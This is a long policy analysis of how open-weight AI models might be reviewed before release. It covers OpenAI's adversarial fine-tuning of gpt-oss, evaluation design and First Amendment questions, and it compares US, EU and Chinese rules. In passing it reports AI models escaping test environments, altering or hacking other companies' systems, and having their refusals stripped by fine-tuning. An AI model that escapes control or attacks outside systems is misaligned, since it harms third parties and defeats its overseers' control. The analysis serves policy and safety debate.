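Permanence is also part of the appeal of open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that open models give users a dependable base that no supplier can change or withdraw. It describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous abilities.

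MacCarthy thinks people exaggerate how hard it would be to restrict a published model. If the US government ordered download sites and cloud companies to drop it, most people would struggle to get or run it. MacCarthy compares this to bans on guns and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some criminals evade them. A banned model would survive on the dark web, but ordinary companies would not want to use it.

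How well such a ban would work depends partly on the model's size. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of the two models it eventually published takes up less than 14 gigabytes and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so people can use it without a cloud company. Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) describes as the best American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even in a similarly compressed form, it would need roughly 580 gigabytes of memory, or at least eight high-end AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much equipment. A ban would therefore work best against the largest models, which are often the most capable, but it would do little to stop a foreign government with its own data centres.

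### Attackers can use a model that nobody tested

A patient who takes an approved drug gets the substance the FDA reviewed, from a factory it has checked. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it, remove its tendency to refuse, or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to define the product. If every altered copy needs its own approval, the regulator could face thousands of applications from people it doesn't know, but if altered copies need no approval, the original licence in effect covers versions nobody has tested. Evidence gathered after release is also harder to use. Doctors can pool thousands of patients' experiences with one molecule, but a report of harm from one altered model may reveal little about the others.

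Some critics conclude that safety controls on open models are pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs (distillation). The reply is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can notice an attack and close the attacker's account.

MacCarthy is more persuasive about dangers that involve no attacker. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Many people who download it will probably leave its safeguards in place, so they will be safer if Meta fixes the problem first.

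Safeguards matter less against deliberate misuse, which is why Tse and colleagues want evaluators to attack the weights directly.

### How OpenAI tested a worst case

OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models. It asked whether a skilled attacker could raise the model to "High" capability under the company's safety policy, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also asked whether publishing the model would add much to what existing open models could already do.

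The testers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They made private versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused a request and had extra training in biology or hacking. They compared these with o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

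The biology version answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 on only one of the four main biology tests, by a single point. The hacking version did no better than o3 on any test, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. Outsiders had a smaller role. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the model. SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed OpenAI's method. The reviewers saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and OpenAI offered them an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had labelled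 high urgency.

OpenAI published both models on 5 August 2025 (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025), about three weeks later than planned. The outside input was only advisory, and OpenAI, which wanted to release the models, made the final decision.

The conclusion still looks reasonable for this model. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training for the comparison but did not do the same for rival open models, so the tests probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the existing danger.

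However, comparing each new model only with those already available can hide a large total rise in risk. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Before it had finished, two more Chinese models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and gpt-oss then seemed to add less risk. In SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss had scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. If ten developers in turn each published a model four points better than the last, the abilities available to everyone would rise by 40 points, but each developer could truthfully report a small increase. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem and advised developers to consider the absolute level of danger as well as the increase.

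### There is no agreed dose, endpoint or control group

A typical drug trial compares patients who take a set dose with similar patients who don't, and measures an outcome such as survival. Evaluators of AI models have not agreed on equivalents for the dose, the comparison group or the outcome.

The closest equivalent to a drug's dose is the amount of effort a model may spend on a task. AISI allowed five attempts at each of its shorter hacking tasks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 percent of their professional-level challenges. That many attempts might alert the owner of a live system, but an attacker searching published code for flaws can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. A reviewer who allows five attempts could therefore clear a model that a reviewer who allows 400 would block.

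The endpoints are harder still to measure, because regulators worry about epidemics and attacks on hospitals, which nobody can stage as a test. Evaluators instead use substitutes, such as written questions about failed laboratory experiments. Drug regulators also use substitutes, including tumour shrinkage, but they can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. Nobody has a comparable way to find out how much a higher score on virology questions raises the chance of an epidemic.

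Hacking is easier to measure, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. But AISI's simulated networks lacked active defenders, so a model that succeeded there might fail against a well-guarded company. AISI also did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do.

The control group is whatever an attacker could use instead, such as a search engine or an older model. For gpt-oss, the control group changed during the tests when two new Chinese models appeared.

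Setting a pass mark in advance would stop a developer from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results, but it would not show that the pass mark corresponds to a real danger.

Carpenter and Ezell consider this mismatch perhaps the most important obstacle to regulating AI as the FDA regulates drugs. Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for and how to measure them. AI regulators may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, and they may not have thought of other dangers at all. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis missed the danger because they did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule whenever an exercise produces a horrific scenario.

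Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop are more optimistic about adapting the FDA's methods. Writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in 2023, they proposed approval requirements at several stages of a model's life. The AI Now Institute thinks these methods fit base models badly, because base models are general-purpose systems that other companies build products on, whereas the FDA approves a drug for a stated use in stated patients. A regulator could more easily judge a product with one purpose, such as reading chest X-rays.

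### What a national bar can do when foreign weights are available

A drug approved only in Germany reaches few Americans, because customs officers, doctors and insurers limit access to it. But Americans can download model weights the day they are published in China. The value of a national bar on release therefore depends partly on how good the available foreign models are.

There are several estimates of how long open models take to match the best closed ones. Raschka, an AI researcher, uses an index of general ability. The research group Epoch AI has a similar index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate index for hacking. AISI ran its own hacking tests in July 2026 and that December published a further comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*.

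| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| Barry, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |
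| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | About 5 months, from June to November |

Through most of 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones. The gap narrowed by July 2026 and has roughly held since. But closed models became much better at hacking in the spring of 2026, and open-weight models are now catching up with those gains. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks.

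When models are improving quickly, a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. On the index Raschka uses, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch in July 2026. That month, American and British government testers gave it an overall hacking score of 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the tests measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

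If the United States had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo on 1 December 2026, anyone who wanted a model that good could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on Raschka's chart and had been available since 4 November. The ban would have hurt Amazon and its customers while providing little protection.

Suppose an American company wanted to publish a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model on the same chart. If the recent lag continued, barring its release could keep that level of ability from the public for perhaps two or three months. Defenders could use the closed model during that time to find and repair flaws. A few months is not long for a hospital to update old software, but the delay could prevent some attacks.

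The availability of foreign models is therefore a good reason to let through a model weaker than them, but a poor reason to ignore a stronger one. It also does not show that lax national rules always undercut strict ones. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, but Carpenter and Ezell note that it moved towards the American approach. Drug companies had a strong reason to meet American standards because they wanted to sell to Americans. A developer that gives its weights away may care less about access to the American market.

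MacCarthy nevertheless wants the United States to make safety compliance a condition of market access for all models, foreign and domestic, and argues that this would give American officials more leverage in safety talks with China.

### Should open models be exempt?

The case for an exemption also rests on benefits of open models beyond privacy and access for researchers. A small company can adapt an open model to its own work and may save money. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models solved every time. A slow or expensive review would burden universities and small developers most.

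Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, the download site, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit to defenders, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

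MacCarthy accepts that open models promote competition and opposes banning them as a class, but thinks developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. Exempting open models, as the White House's voluntary testing programme reportedly does, would also give companies an incentive to avoid review of a dangerous model by publishing its weights, even though they could never reverse that release.

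These arguments suggest adjusting the review to the danger and cost of each release, for instance by quickly clearing a small model that adds nothing to what people can already download. They give little reason to exempt the most capable open model in the world.

### Are weights speech?

Companies have no general constitutional right to sell an unapproved drug, but the US First Amendment protects the right to publish. If weights are speech, a regulator whose approval is required before release resembles Maryland's film censors, and courts might require the safeguards from *Freedman*.

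In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, sued the State Department for refusing to let him publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled that source code, the text that programmers write, could be protected speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. The court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, but other courts adopted similar reasoning.

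*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) accepts that source code can be speech but argues that weights are different, because they are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot understand by reading and their main purpose is to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein borrows an analogy from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. A padlock may be the best way to teach someone how padlocks work, but that does not make the padlock speech.

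Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. Paradis argues that a language model is made from human speech, and that its developers choose which writing to include and how much emphasis to give it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC. The Supreme Court protects people who select and arrange the speech of others, including when they use algorithms. Paradis also argues that it doesn't matter that people can't read weights, because they can't read the data on a CD without a machine either.

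On this view, courts should apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict creating or publishing language models. The government would have to show that such a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

The comparison with a CD is limited because a CD player reproduces what the musicians recorded, while a model can write attack code that its developers never saw or intended to publish. A regulator who blocks a model for that reason is not judging the political opinions in its output. But Paradis also describes Chinese officials checking whether models express approved ideas, which shows how a government could abuse a general power to license weights.

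Neither position settles whether a particular restriction would survive in court. Rozenshtein acknowledges that someone might publish weights as a political protest, which the First Amendment would protect to some extent. Paradis notes that national security laws sometimes survive strict scrutiny. In 2001 a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

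The question was still open in October 2026, when *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommended building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whatever the answer. That seems prudent, since a court could otherwise strike down the system after regulators had come to rely on it.

### The argument over an FDA for AI

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon softened Hassett's statement.

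*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that an FDA-style system for AI would repeat the FDA's worst mistakes across the whole economy. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another decade to approve it for high blood pressure. Delaying an AI model could hold back medical research, software security and much else at once. The article also argues that large companies could pay for lawyers and wait for approval, while start-ups and open-source developers could not.

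Delay is a serious objection to reviewing models before release. The article contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which many AI models remain current. The FDA's own review usually takes less than a year of that time, but even a ten-month review would use up most of a model's useful life. A review of AI models would probably have to take weeks, as OpenAI's extra testing of gpt-oss did.

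The main argument for required approval is that developers have a financial interest in deciding that their own models are safe. Carpenter and Ezell expect companies to test more thoroughly when a regulator can refuse permission. OpenAI ran demanding tests without that threat, but it also set its own standard and did not adopt three urgent outside recommendations. A less careful company could do much less. The case for checking before release is also stronger for model weights, which nobody can recall once they are published, than for a product that a regulator can remove later.

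Enforcement would require a large organisation. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce oversees AI developers. Regulators may be able to detect the training of the largest models, because it requires enormous computing power. Altering a published model requires far less, so it would be much harder to detect.

Carpenter and Ezell do not regard these obstacles as permanent. The first national drug law, passed in 1906, let the government inspect and remove products but gave it no veto over new drugs. Better statistics, pharmacology and clinical trials later made stricter review practical. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could similarly learn from lighter rules, such as requirements to register models and report incidents. But they acknowledge that learning gradually is risky because the most severe accidents may be hard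 to recover from.

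## What would a bad evaluation do under present AI rules and bills?

No US federal statute requires a developer to wait for an evaluator's verdict before publishing a model's weights. In the earlier example, where an outside tester uses a model to break into hospital software the day before its planned release, state laws may require the company to disclose some of its safety work, but they generally do not make it hold the model back. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would give a bad finding more force. The European Union and China already have binding rules, though neither set fits downloadable weights well.

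### How voluntary is the White House's testing?

A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day review of advanced models. In August the administration finalised its testing framework, which exempts open-weight models. A September accord added commitments with December deadlines. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most capable models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

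This is a sharp change of policy. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the administration had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security, and had mostly tried to override state safety laws. Its statements changed after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking.

A bad result in these tests is officially only advisory, since a developer may decline to take part. But Hashim and colleagues write, in a passing remark in a newsletter, that a Senate bill requiring approval for each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A large developer might treat a request as an order because it may sell to federal agencies and needs officials' goodwill on chips, data centres and future laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes Anthropic as having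 been "targeted by a capricious executive branch".

Informal pressure also lacks the protections of a clinical hold. A developer that withholds a model at an official's request may get no written reasons or deadline for an answer, and it has no formal order to challenge in court. The public also learns little, since the August framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it.

State laws are more open but no stricter. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and lets the state seek a penalty from a company that breaks its plan. A company could therefore face a penalty for releasing a model after a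 bad evaluation if it had promised not to release such a model, but the risk of a penalty would be lower for a company that had promised less.

In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for mandatory independent evaluations and binding standards set by the government. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, the groups argue that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

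### The FRONTIER Act's temporary orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows in detail how a federal block might work. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The bill covers only models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, so a model below that threshold would fall outside it however badly the model did in a test.

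The July text covers open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. It also gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had hosted a model safely for six months could not assume that the old assessment covered releasing the weights. Giving outsiders the model mainly for testing does not count as deployment, so the bill allows staged release.

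The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful oversight, or a model escaping control. Information does not count if people can find it in a similar form somewhere other than another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not excuse its model's instructions for making a virus merely by showing that a Chinese open model gives the same ones. This would partly address the problem of many developers each reporting a small increase in danger. A court might still have to decide whether help that anyone can get from a downloaded model is "not publicly available", since the bill also uses that phrase.

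Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report to the company and the department at least every six months. It would judge whether, with the company's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is closer to the FDA's test for drugs than to the NRC's test for reactors, which doesn't consider the benefits of electricity.

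An ordinary bad report would be advisory. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it plans to do, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether that is enough. The company would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report. Verifiers have a reason to be candid, because they can lose their licence if they pass a model without flagging that it is inadequately protected and the problem later comes to light.

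A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. In the imagined case, a verifier that found such a risk on Thursday might not report it until Sunday, two days after the company had published the weights. The bill has no waiting period to prevent this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, a developer must publish its own report on a new model "before or when" it deploys the model. A three-day delay would often matter little for a hosted model, because the Secretary could still order the company to withdraw it.

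If the Secretary did act in time, the order would have suspensive effect. Suppose the bill were law and the Secretary served a provisional order on Monday 7 December 2026:

- The company would have until 17 December to ask for a hearing.
- The Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, so by 16 January at the latest.
- The provisional order would lapse by 21 January unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order.
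- A final order issued on 20 January would lapse on 20 April, unless the Secretary made a new finding, based on the facts at that time, and renewed it for up to 90 days.

The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the provisional order, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. At the hearing, the Secretary would have the burden of proof. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request from the company to lift the order.

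The company would have to go to court to challenge the order. Apart from some constitutional claims, it could not sue until the Secretary issued a final order, and then only in the federal district court in Washington. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. Under *Freedman*, a film censor has to start the lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on expiry dates to stop a weak order from lasting indefinitely.

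The order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to a student working alone to alter weights they had already downloaded. Anyone bound by the order who broke it could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, or up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation.

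The word "imminent" could make the bill hard to apply to open-weight models. The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one, which fits a model that is breaking into computers now. But a model that could help a novice make a pathogen might cause no harm for a year after publication, and an order would do little good once the model is published. To act in time, the Secretary would have to argue that the danger is impending before publication because publication would make it permanent.

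Under the July text, no federal official, including the President, could limit a developer's use or release of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and a developer could sue over any attempt. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would also take away tools that officials might want for a danger Congress had not foreseen. Officials could still act for other reasons.

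### What supporters and critics made of it

Supporters like the bill's use of private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for Congress to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged. He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by the policy group Institute for Security and Technology, assesses a different proposed framework and identifies difficulties with relying on verifiers. It points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. But a review requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had the staff and tools to keep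 up with each release. The EPA's experience with new chemicals suggests that Congress may not provide the staff.

Critics also objected to the July bill because it would override new state requirements that AI developers disclose risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Bullock had called the bill's much longer predecessor the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

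Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. It keeps the independent verifiers and the government's power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Bills with a stronger bar

Review under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would be prohibitive. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a bad or unfinished evaluation would prevent its release. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent organisations to do the testing.

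The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December.

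*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Sara Jacobs's office, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs argues that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Maloy says developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a model goes into wide use, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the company. All three sponsors want states to remain free to adopt stronger protections.

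Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three current ones, but criticise its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, developers will have released open-weight models better than today's best closed models well before those measures start.

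One objection to the SAFE draft is that it would end open releases, and its liability rules partly support this objection. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, perhaps including actions by copies they no longer control. The safety standards could also end open releases if they required a model's refusals to survive determined tampering.

However, a standard based on what a model can do would allow the release of a weak open model even if others could remove its refusals. The charge is therefore most convincing for the most capable models, which also most need review. For smaller models, much would depend on whether courts held the original developer responsible for harm caused by a copy that someone else had altered.

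Companies had already disagreed over open weights that summer. According to the technology writer Mike Masnick, Nvidia organised an open letter in July 2026 after the administration considered limiting open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it appeared. Anthropic did not sign, but said it did not want a ban. Masnick replied that the restrictions Anthropic did want would remove everything that makes open models good.

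Under an older Senate bill, the effect of a bad evaluation would depend on how the bar on deployment is worded. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make the Energy Department test the most powerful models. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's safety criteria. But according to the security company ObjectSecurity, the condition is that developers comply with the programme's obligations, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations.

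Under ObjectSecurity's reading of the bill, a developer might give the department everything it asked for, fail the tests and still publish the model. Participation would be compulsory, but the result would be advisory. The bill's text on Congress.wiki partly supports this reading, because it requires the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days. Congress would have less need for that recommendation if the bill already created a full approval system.

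Another proposal, a bipartisan bill described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Such an order would come too late for weights already published. A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

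### Anthropic's draft and the need for a judge

Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would make the government go to court to block a model, as it must to stop a merger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

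The thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. Private evaluators would notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, Hashim reports, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

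A reasonable argument for involving a judge is that an administration could use a power to block models against a company it dislikes, while a court would require evidence. Requiring the government to sue also protects a small developer that could not afford to challenge an official's decision.

But a judge may need weeks to understand a disputed test. Unless developers had to wait in the meantime, as merging companies do, Anthropic's procedure would work tolerably for a hosted model but poorly for open weights, because a developer could publish them before the department had filed anything.

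Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected instead that the draft told the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. He also thought the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending such a model over catastrophic risk.

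The draft's rules for evaluators caused further disagreement. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim did credit the draft with better company security rules than the FRONTIER Act, and with provisions for automated AI research and for models that escape containment.

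Anthropic told Politico that the draft followed "sensible" policies the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Europe can order a withdrawal, and China can refuse a service

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can publish a general-purpose model without prior approval, but the European Commission can intervene afterwards. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the developer reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is up to the developer to challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

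The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect in August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act treats open models more leniently unless they are very capable. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence, along with information about its architecture and use, need not prepare some of the technical documents required of other developers. This exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including by simulated attack, and must reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission may also evaluate the model itself or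 appoint independent experts to do so.

The Commission could not fully "recall" an open-weight model, since private copies would survive. Also, under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model counts as a new provider only if the alteration uses roughly a third or more of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's refusals.

China controls entry more directly, but its main rules concern services. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials review the service and can keep it from launching, so a bad review is in effect prohibitive for a public chatbot.

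The measures do not cover organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company that only posts weights may fall outside them. A Chinese company that also runs a chatbot would have to file for that service. The required assessment gives much attention to political content, and a model could pass it and still be dangerously good at hacking.

### How the instruments compare

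| Rule or bill | Open weights covered? | Who tests | Effect of a bad finding | If the reviewer is silent | Who must go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, August 2026 | No | Federal government | Advisory | The developer may publish | Neither side |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Yes, for the most capable models | Mainly the developer | Mostly advisory | The developer may publish | The state, to collect a penalty |
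| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, above the computing threshold | Licensed private verifiers | Advisory, unless the Secretary issues a temporary order | The developer may publish | The developer, after a final order |
| MONITOR Act | Presumably | Independent organisations | Prohibitive | The developer may not publish | Presumably the developer |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Presumably | Government evaluators | The Secretary may block release | Presumably, the developer may publish if the model meets the standards | Presumably the developer |
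| Anthropic's draft | Presumably | Private evaluators | Advisory, unless a court blocks the model | The developer may publish | The government |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Presumably | Energy Department | Prohibitive or advisory, depending on the reading | The developer must still comply with the programme | Presumably the developer |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with an exemption from some duties | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Advisory, until the Commission intervenes | The developer may publish | The developer |
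| China's interim measures | Public services, but not clearly weights alone | The developer and officials | Prohibitive for the service | The service may not launch | The developer |

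## Which features would transfer to review of open-weight models?

The bills before Congress already include features of older regimes, such as temporary orders and licensed private inspectors. Each feature worked in its original setting because other conditions were in place, such as one company controlling the whole supply of a drug. Only some of those conditions hold for model weights, so judging the features one at a time is more useful than asking whether AI needs its own FDA.

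### Deadlines and silence

A fixed deadline with a stated default keeps a slow agency from holding up harmless activities. Drug trials and mergers, for example, may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. That default is tolerable for a drug trial because a mistake affects only a few dozen people. It is riskier for open-weight models, because if an overworked agency overlooks dangerous weights, anyone in the world can download them within hours of release.

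OpenAI nevertheless proposed this default in a June 2026 blueprint for federal law. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI ran out of time or staff. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a rule would be weakest when evaluators are busiest, and suggests a limited extension after a missed deadline.

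If the agency reached its deadline without a decision, the law could let the developer offer hosted access but require it to withhold the weights for one further period of perhaps 30 days. This compromise isn't available for drugs, but it could work for AI models because the developer can withdraw hosted access later. Customers would get to use a harmless model on time, and the agency would still have to finish its review. The law would also need to limit pauses agreed with the developer, since such pauses have stretched many of the EPA's 90-day chemical reviews past 180 days.

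A review deadline only works if there are enough reviewers. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, Bullock reports. Britain's nuclear regulator had around £90 million and 700 staff, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). The Institute for Security and Technology expects experts to be scarcer than computers, because AI companies pay them much more. Evaluators could also start work before the review period begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes placing them inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun to do so.

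### Written reasons and a way to fix the problem

When the FDA puts a trial on hold, it lists the defects and the steps that would correct them. By contrast, on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who was not a US national, and Anthropic disabled both models. The government had not published the order when Just Security ran Bullock's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, which takes no position on whether the decision was wise but criticises the lack of due process for the company.

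Written reasons would transfer easily. However, the public version would have to leave out some details, because a precise account of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could help an attacker do the same.

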